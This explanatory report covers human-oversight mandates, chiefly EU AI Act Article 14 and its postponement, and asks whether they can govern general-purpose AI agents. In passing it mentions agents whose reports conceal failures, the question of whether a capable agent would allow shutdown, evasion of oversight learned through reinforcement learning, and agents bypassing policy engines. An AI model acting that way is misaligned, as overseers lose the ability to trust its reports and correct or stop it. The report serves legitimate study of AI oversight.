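# Human-oversight mandates in AI regulation and their reach over general-purpose agents

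## What human-oversight laws demand, and what general-purpose agents do

A human-oversight mandate is a legal duty to ensure that a person can supervise, review, stop or overrule an AI system or its decision. The European Union imposes such duties in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, and in its older data protection law. Several US states have put them into health insurance law and into rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The Pentagon has a policy on human judgment in the use of weapons.

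The reasoning behind these rules is much the same everywhere. Automated systems make mistakes, some of them serious, and a person watching may catch them. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), researchers broadly understand human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person who typically has the authority to influence the system's behavior or effects. That authority matters as much as the watching, since a person without it could see an error but not stop it.

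Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with single-purpose software in mind, such as a program declared to be for scoring loan applicants. A general-purpose agent is an AI product that plans and acts, using software tools, on many kinds of tasks that the user chooses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU adopted its AI Act before agents came into wide use. They argue that the act rests on assumptions that suit conventional systems better, for instance that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in service.

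### Four kinds of mandate

Laws that promise human oversight impose quite different duties, and on different parties. Four kinds recur:

1. A design duty: whoever builds the system must build it so that people can oversee it.
2. A staffing duty: whoever uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.
3. A decision duty: a person must take the decision, or approve it, before it takes effect.
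4. A review right: someone affected by a decision can have a person look at it again afterwards.

The AI Act contains a design duty and a staffing duty. Article 14's design duty falls on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26's staffing duty falls on the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the act subjects to strict requirements because of their intended use or their role in a regulated product.

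Gardhouse and colleagues read the act as leaving a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must appoint trained people with authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. But the deployer is not clearly required to carry out the measures the provider specifies.

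Decision duties are more direct. Some US states, for example, allow only clinicians to deny health insurance claims. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) reports that lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the decision itself. Article 22 also gives people a review right, which lets them obtain human intervention after the decision. Colorado and California include human review in their rules on consequential decisions, which are those that significantly affect a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care.

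These duties also differ in how much work they require and when. A decision duty takes somebody's time in every case, so a company with many cases has a reason to spend as little time as possible on each. A review right requires almost no work until someone invokes it, and people invoke it only if they know that a machine made the decision and think a complaint is worth the trouble. The provider does most of the work for a design duty before anyone uses the product, but a feature such as a stop button helps only if someone is there to use it.

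### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. People use both phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux propose to define them by the person's causal role. Under their definitions, a process with a human in the loop produces no decision without that person's contribution, while a human on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs without them.

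On one influential scale of automation, the computer acts at one level if the human approves, and at the next level up the human has a limited time to veto the action. Baum and Laux treat that single step as a change in kind. For a legal rule they seem right, because a human who doesn't respond blocks the action under the approval rule but allows it under the veto rule.

On this account, a decision duty puts a person in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a person on the loop. A review right fits less neatly because the reviewer corrects a particular decision, as a person on the loop would, but only after it has taken effect.

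Putting a person in the loop guarantees very little by itself. A mandatory sign-off counts as being in the loop even if the person signs mechanically. Baum and Laux state that an overseer also needs the capacity, information and authority to be effective.

Timing matters too, particularly for a person on the loop, who can watch live and step in, review records later, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tutors read logs of students' chats with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. Such review improves the system's later behaviour but does not change the original answer. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though somebody may have adjusted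 the braking thresholds beforehand. One driver can hold all of these positions in a single trip. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that operate too fast and at too large a scale for live supervision.

All of these arrangements are vulnerable to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow advice that is wrong. Researchers first documented both errors with older automation, in aviation and other settings, and have since found the bias in AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result, and a law can influence at least the last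 two.

### How a general-purpose agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which the AI Act would usually class as a general-purpose AI model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, an email account, a calendar or a payment page. The user states a goal, but nobody writes out the steps beforehand. The model drafts a plan and issues a function call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then changes the plan if necessary and issues the next call, repeating the process until it classes the goal as met or stops without meeting it.

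The European Commission, which helps enforce the AI Act, similarly describes agents as taking in input from their environment and executing actions that may affect it. The act has no separate category for agents. The Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and also count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model of this kind, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among its uses, and apartment hunting among its demonstrations. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a two-bedroom flat near a new office, under a certain rent, and to arrange a viewing this week. The agent searches several listing sites and discards most of the results. It fills in enquiry forms with the user's name, phone number and salary. It checks the calendar, moves a dentist's appointment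 to make room, and books two viewings. One landlord requires a deposit to hold a flat, so the agent pays it.

A credit-scoring tool turns an applicant's financial record into a number, which a loan officer or another program then uses. The provider can state the tool's purpose in the manual, and a regulator can attach duties to that purpose. The flat-hunting agent has no such fixed purpose, because its provider doesn't choose its tasks. The same product could also screen tenants for a landlord, which is a decision about someone's access to housing.

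An agent also gives its overseer far more to check than a single output such as a credit score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents producing a mass of intermediate actions and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them. If the agent misreads a weekly rent as a monthly one at an early step, the error carries forward, and the result can be useless even if every later step is competent. Reading only the agent's final summary is a poor remedy because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures.

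An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo. A bank can correct a wrong score, but nobody can recall a salary figure from a stranger's inbox, and the deposit may be gone. The difference is one of degree, since the bank's applicant may have lost a house before the correction. Gardhouse and colleagues explain why this problem weakens two standard safeguards. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. An emergency shutdown triggered by specified events works only if someone has foreseen those events, and an agent often operates in situations that nobody foresaw.

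The main illustration is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the failure matters for oversight because it was spread over many small transactions. A supervisor waiting for one plainly wrong output to reject could have waited a long time.

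The tasks are also getting longer. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the time a human expert would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

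These figures come largely from software tasks and measure how long an expert would take; the agent may finish far sooner. They also do not show that the work is good enough to use unchecked. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is awkward for an overseer because, on the March estimate, an agent has roughly even odds of completing a task that would take an expert about 12 hours, and someone has to check whether it succeeded.

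Many agents already pause to ask for permission, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) seems to overstate the problem when it calls human approval of each step impossible by construction for an agent on a long task. But repeated requests can lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A more promising approach, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends, is to match oversight to the stakes and require approval only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved. In the flat-hunting case, the agent would ask before paying the deposit, but it would ask before sharing the user's salary only if someone had thought to include that among the actions requiring approval.

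### Reach, power and survival

To judge any of these mandates, it helps to ask whether it reaches general-purpose agents, whether it gives a person real power over the outcome, and whether it has survived political pressure or could. A mandate that meets one of these tests is not much more likely to meet the others.

If a law requires human approval and the user clicks "approve" forty times an hour without reading, the company has a human in the loop, but the mandate hasn't changed the outcome. Some rules encourage such nominal oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how a law that exempts systems in which a human plays a role gives companies an incentive to say there is a human in the loop and keep the details vague. The GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions creates the same incentive, unless regulators and courts insist that the human's role be meaningful.

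A rule that only a clinician may deny a health insurance claim could give that clinician real power, but it would not apply to an agent that books flats or edits customer records. The AI Act's oversight article is similarly limited because it covers only high-risk systems. Most agents are AI systems under the act, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

Whether a mandate survives is a separate question from whether it works, because a legislature can repeal or postpone an effective rule. In the United States, federal law could also displace a state's mandate, which is called preemption, even if the state wanted to keep it. More powerful mandates may even be less likely to survive. Effective oversight can be expensive, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, and it weakens the main selling point of an agent, which is that it works without supervision. The most demanding mandates would therefore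 probably attract the most determined opposition, while a rule that a company can satisfy by ticking a box may last for decades because few people object to it. Political pressure can also lead to delay instead of repeal. In June 2026 the EU kept its human-oversight article but postponed the high-risk obligations to which it belongs, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

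## The EU AI Act's human-oversight article and its postponement

The EU's 2026 amendments did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online edition of the act that flags new wording, shows this, as does *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Because of the postponement, the article's requirements do not yet apply, and the makers of agents have about a year to work out whether their products could meet them.

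### The five paragraphs of Article 14

Paragraph 1 gives providers the basic duty to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. On a natural reading, "effectively" rules out an overseer who can observe the system but not change anything. Because oversight must take place while the system is in use, a yearly audit would not be enough.

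Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't use oversight to excuse a badly made product. The paragraph covers both use for the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The act's definition of such misuse includes misuse that may result from interaction with other AI systems, which will matter for an agent that deals with other companies' agents.

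Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. More autonomy should presumably mean stronger oversight, though the paragraph gives no scale for either. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes as high-risk a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. Paragraph 3 would allow its provider either to build in a pause before every rejection or to write in the manual that the customer's staff should look over the rejections on Fridays. The second option is much cheaper for the provider. Whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk when somebody uses it for recruitment is a harder question.

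Paragraph 4 is the most specific. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able to:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
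- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (b) is the weakest of these because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and a person can be aware of a habit of clicking "approve" and still follow it. All five also carry the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider initially judges what is proportionate.

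Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The act's record-keeping article requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the match. Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that puts a person in the loop, in the sense that the deployer cannot act without human confirmation.

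The two-person check has a wide exception, however. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are presumably among the main users of such systems, so legislators can remove the check from many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

### The deployer's duties and the fines

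The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign people to oversee the system, give them the necessary authority and support, and monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the system may pose a risk even when staff follow those instructions, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. The deployer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems are involved in decisions about them.

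Gardhouse and colleagues seem to overstate somewhat their complaint that deployers are not clearly required to carry out the oversight measures their providers specify. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 obliges providers to describe the oversight measures in those instructions. Together, the two articles seem to make the measures binding on deployers. This is still open to argument, because Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when they implement the measures. A company could claim that assigning one employee to review four hundred rejections is a matter of internal organisation. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case when they call the monitoring duty passive, because its content depends on the provider's instructions, and sparse instructions lead to little monitoring.

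Private users are not deployers, so they have whatever protection the provider designed in, and no one has a duty to watch.

Providers and deployers that breach their obligations face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the amended penalty article reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, caps fines at the lower of the two figures for companies slightly above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

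The Omnibus also strengthens enforcement in a way that directly affects agents. When the same company or group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise that system, with some exceptions. This rule would cover an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model. The AI Office can impose the ordinary fines and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. A large provider that ignored Article 14 after 2027 would therefore risk serious financial penalties, assuming the AI Office can tell whether the oversight is effective.

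### Can anyone oversee an agent in the way Article 14 describes?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that paragraph 4 naively assumes that a system can make its relevant behaviour understandable to an overseer in real time, and that halting the system or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They doubt that either assumption holds for agents.

The doubt about legibility is the stronger one. Speed is part of the problem, but an agent may also hand parts of a task to other agents whose work the overseer doesn't see. The company that sells a recruitment agent often does not make the language model inside it, yet it has to help overseers interpret outputs and detect failures, which requires detailed knowledge of how the model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act's disclosure rules for model makers are not detailed enough to supply that knowledge. The agent's provider could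 therefore be required to give its customers an explanation that it has no means of obtaining.

Point (d) allows an overseer to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, but many of an agent's outputs are acts that nobody can fully undo. Once a candidate has read a rejection email, for example, none of the three fully restores the earlier situation. The power in point (d) is therefore much more useful before such an act than after it.

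The objection seems weaker on halting, because the agent stops if the surrounding software stops running the model's function calls. The harder requirement in point (e) is that the system stop "in a safe state". If someone halts the recruitment agent when it has rejected half the applicants and booked three of the others into one interview slot, it has stopped, but not in a safe state. A deeper worry is whether a capable agent would allow people to shut it down at all, a question on which Gardhouse and colleagues cite theoretical work. Nannini and colleagues list evasion of oversight, which reinforcement learning may produce, among the compliance problems specific to agents.

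The objection could be right about the facts without the law being at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the act's approach is ill-suited to autonomous systems. Nannini and colleagues start from similar facts but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about at least one class of product. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the act's essential requirements. On that view, Article 14 limits what companies may sell for high-risk uses, and it excludes agents that people cannot oversee.

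The text favours the second reading. The phrase "when technically feasible" qualifies only the measures a provider builds into the system, and nothing in the article excuses a system because it is hard to oversee. The best counterargument rests on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which a provider might interpret broadly enough to reduce some of the five abilities to very little. Using it to eliminate them entirely would be odd, though, since paragraph 1 would still require effective oversight.

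### Setting the limits before the agent acts

Perhaps overseers don't need to follow an agent in real time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of setting limits in advance into a full account in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They accept that approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and that looking for patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. So they move most of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts.

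Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She first writes what they call a normative agenda, which contains rules and constraints, the values behind them, and escalation conditions, which are events that require the agent to hand a matter back to her. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications for its choices, and revises the agenda for the next round.

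The scheme borrows from an older theory of supervisory control, in which the supervisor of an automated process plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. Automation makes monitoring harder to do well, so the supervisor's effort shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Baum and colleagues also consider a case in which the agent declines low-priority meetings and each refusal looks sensible, but over the weeks a student loses all contact with her supervisor, the head of the group. If the supervisor's agenda never distinguished supervision from routine requests, the error is hers, which they call a specification failure. If the software could not turn her agenda into something the agent could use, or the agent didn't follow it, the provider is at fault. If the pattern was visible in the logs but she never read them,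 it is an inspection failure. They argue that she owes the student an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she could have taken precautions. Whether anyone should blame her is a separate question that depends on the explanation.

Baum and colleagues think that this arguably counts as oversight under Article 14. They divide each task into specification, action and inspection, so writing the agenda happens while the system is in use, as paragraph 1 requires. Paragraph 3 also supports their reading, because measures suited to the system's level of autonomy need not involve live supervision. But points (a) and (e) still require an overseer who can monitor the system and stop it, and a deployer who only wrote an agenda and checked the logs weekly could do neither. Baum and colleagues propose advance oversight only as a complement to live intervention, with the escalation conditions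 determining when a person steps in.

The escalation conditions are the weak point because, like emergency shutdowns, they work only if somebody has foreseen the triggering event. An agenda that includes values as well as triggers might cover unforeseen events, but only if the agent applies those values roughly as its principal would, so the safeguard would depend on the good behaviour it was supposed to secure.

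Baum and colleagues themselves warn of an illusion of control. Agendas, inspection records and revision histories are the kind of paperwork that satisfies a regulator, and a company can produce all of it without changing what the agent does. They claim only that their requirements make such "oversight theatre" easier to recognise, which is probably the right claim to make.

### Asking for approval only when it matters

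*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a more mechanical reply, a policy engine outside the agent that checks each proposed step before it happens and sends only some of them to a person. Its main advantage over ordinary access controls is that it takes account of what the agent has already done. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but emailing an outsider straight after reading the database may be a leak, which a check that looks at one step at a time would miss.

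For each rule, the engine considers the agent's registered identity and purpose, the steps so far, the proposed step and a shared record of what the organisation's agents have done. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that the step would break the rule. If the scores are p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined risk is

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose the recruitment agent is about to email an outside referee. One rule scores external messages by the sensitivity of the data the agent has touched, which here is level 3 of 5, giving 0.6. Another rule scores the length of the task, and the agent has used 40 of its 200 permitted steps, giving 0.2. The combined risk is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.68. The engine then allows the step, pauses the agent (for instance to ask a person), or blocks the step and ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation has chosen.

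Kaptein and colleagues value human approval but argue that it is not sufficient on its own. A fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. The steps before a request may already contain the violation. An attacker can also steer an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. They conclude that a company that sends every action to a human reviewer complies with the wording of Article 14 but defeats its purpose.

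The second half of that conclusion is persuasive, but the first half is open to doubt. Article 14 uses the word "effectively" and requires measures commensurate with the context of use. A reviewer who faces a request every few seconds has no effective means of oversight, so blanket approval arguably fails the letter of the article too. The article does not require approval of individual actions outside the biometric rule, so a deployer that chooses selective approval is not asking for an exemption from the text.

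Selective approval also partly solves the problem with reversal. If the engine pauses the recruitment agent before it sends a rejection, the overseer can override the decision before it takes effect, and the pause provides a safe state in which to stop.

The difficulty is in writing the rules, because one that looks strict can easily let nearly everything through. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives an example rule that blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears among its earlier steps. Taken literally, a single approval early in the task would unlock every later external action, including ones the reviewer did not foresee. Kaptein and colleagues recognize the general issue and list what an approval unlocks among the things a policy has to settle.

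The numbers also warrant caution. The formula treats the scores as independent probabilities, but in the one implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations. That implementation is a product of Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. Kaptein and colleagues present their contribution as conceptual and report no experiments, and the account by Baum and colleagues is philosophical, so neither reply offers evidence that overseers using it would catch more errors.

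The engine can prevent an action only if it sits between the agent and its tools. A deployer that rents an agent from another company may receive only logs, which would let it discover violations but not stop them. An agent that can write and run its own code might also bypass the engine. Both problems put the responsibility back on the provider, who decides whether the product has a place to intervene. Paragraph 3 lets the provider leave measures to the deployer, but the provider probably has to build the important ones into a rented agent.

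### The standards that are supposed to fill in the detail

Article 14 is very short for a rule that engineers have to build to. Lawmakers left the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act.

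In May 2023, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

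One of the missing standards is prEN 18229-1, a draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues describe it as a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage of formal outside comment, by early 2026. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote.

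It is hard to predict what the standard will require of agents. Nannini and colleagues infer from the law that any standard implementing Article 14 must deal with the gap in oversight that arises when a system carries out many steps on its own, but they do not claim to be reporting what the draft says. They also cite a more pessimistic forecast by The Future Society, the think tank where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

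Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned about who writes the standards. Most members of the responsible committee come from industry. Academics and civil society groups are free to take part, but they often lack the money or don't know that they can. If the committee decided that a log file and a stop button amount to effective oversight, a provider could rely on that decision until somebody rebutted the presumption of compliance.

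The Commission can also issue binding common specifications if the standards process fails, and the Omnibus directs it to prepare guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Nannini and colleagues note that the Commission had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the act, but only in a new annex of codes for the bodies that test and certify systems, where agents share a code with other "emerging AI technologies". The code helps to show which testers are competent to assess an agent, but it creates no new duty for the agent's provider.

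### How the EU postponed the article

The missing standards became the main official reason for the delay. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The Parliament and the Council, the two bodies that adopt EU laws, preferred fixed dates.

Sources disagree about when the European Parliament and the Council adopted the law. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, which appears to be a mistake. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* also gives 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days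 before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

Article 14 and the other high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The European Union justifies the delay on practical grounds in the recitals, which explain a law's reasons. Standards, national supervisory authorities and arrangements for testing products were all late. Compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs. The Council also cited competitiveness and legal certainty in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The practical argument is strong for Article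 14, because a provider trying to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "effectively" meant, with no standard to follow and in some countries perhaps no authority to ask.

However, a standard is only one way of showing compliance. The requirements have been in the adopted text since 2024, and a provider could have started then on giving overseers the five abilities in paragraph 4. The delay also sets an unfortunate precedent, because the industry that gains from it dominates the committee whose lateness helped to justify it. Even if nobody worked slowly on purpose, the incentives are poor. Meanwhile, the people these systems rank and score will wait longer for protection.

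Parliament's vote is weak evidence of how members weighed these arguments, because the same package banned applications that create fake nude images of real people. A member who disliked the delay might well have supported the package because of that ban. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against, and 174 abstentions.

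The delay will last longer for some products than the dates suggest, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. This gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

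Agents may benefit less from this exemption than other software. Their makers replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model can change how an agent plans and which tools it uses. If that counts as a significant change in design, an agent would lose its exemption at the first major upgrade. The regulation doesn't settle this point, and providers will have an incentive to describe their upgrades as minor.

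The Omnibus kept the wording of Article 14 but narrowed its application. It removes AI in machinery from the article's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the application of Article 14 where sector-specific law already gives at least equal protection. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applied to every AI system, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well, and now need only take measures to support that understanding. The earlier duty was the nearest thing to a competence requirement for people who supervise ordinary agents at work.

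The fixed dates have one advantage for supporters of Article 14, which is that its duties no longer depend on the standards being ready. If prEN 18229-1 is still unfinished in December 2027, the article will apply anyway, and providers will have to interpret it themselves. They could then make the same complaint about missing standards that persuaded lawmakers in 2026, and lawmakers would need only another amendment to postpone the article again.

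## When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk in the EU

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so an agent must have a stop button and the other oversight measures only if it is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An office agent will rarely be a safety component, so its status usually depends on Annex III.

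The act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An agent therefore isn't high-risk merely because it can rank job applicants; by that standard, every capable chatbot would be. But advertising it for that use can make it high-risk, even if the manual doesn't mention it. The provider has to decide whether the product is high-risk before putting it on the market, and a product can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

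The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give the fullest official account of this test. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but they show how regulators are likely to begin applying the test.

The Commission's draft guidelines describe Annex III as exhaustive, but it omits some decisions that matter a great deal to people. Screening tenants for a landlord, for instance, is not itself a listed use. It might count as assessing creditworthiness, which the Commission interprets as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). An agent that rejected tenants because of their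 references or their pets would probably not count as high-risk.

### Products sold for any task

Providers tend to advertise their agents as able to help with whatever work comes up. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs is for any agent that can read a folder of documents.

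A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or general presentation promote the excluded use. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. The law firm DLA Piper reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed products, and suggests that it may set a high bar. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Slaughter and May suggests that providers may want to revisit their sales materials and terms. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) is a little more cautious, and reports that the purpose of a broadly marketed product "may potentially" include high-risk uses, where the draft uses "will".

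Paragraph 12 fits the act's definitions rather awkwardly. The act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission here treats foreseeability as a sign that a use falls within that purpose. The definition of intended purpose also refers to a "specific context and conditions of use", and "any task" names no specific context or conditions.

A provider that offers help with any office task seems to have offered help with ranking CVs, even without naming it, because ranking CVs is ordinary office work. The same argument is much less convincing for examining asylum claims, which Annex III also lists but which few buyers of an office agent would have in mind.

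### Adding a person or dividing the work

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft, putting a human in the loop would not take a product out of the high-risk category, because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight as a reason to avoid the label.

One of the draft's examples is a tool that scores applicants and produces a "top 5" for recruiters, who can review and override the result. The tool is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another tool runs background checks, and a caseworker formally reviews the applicants, but those it flags as risky may be excluded before anyone opens their files.

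This is one of the draft's better features, because a company would gain nothing by adding a human reviewer in name only. Human involvement can still matter for the exemptions, where it can help show that the system's own task is minor.

A provider also can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts data from CVs, another scores them, and a third writes to the applicants. Under paragraph 75, they count as a single system if their linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. Paragraph 76 excludes components that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence the decision.

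*Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the reply to the Commission from the software industry's trade group, BSA, objects that paragraph 75 treats the developer of a component as the developer of the whole. Paragraph 75 classifies the combination without naming anyone as its provider, so the objection isn't quite accurate. But BSA has reason to worry about paragraph 90, under which a component that would otherwise be exempt is itself high-risk if it belongs to such a combination. For example, a company's harmless CV parser could become high-risk because of what a customer connects to it.

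Agents add a difficulty that the draft's general rules do not resolve. The provider must assess a system's purpose before marketing it, but an agent may choose its tools and helpers while it works. If it delegates the scoring to another company's agent, nobody configured that combination beforehand. The provider of the delegating agent seems the natural candidate for responsibility, but the Commission has not yet confirmed this.

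### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category if its provider shows that it does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
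- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

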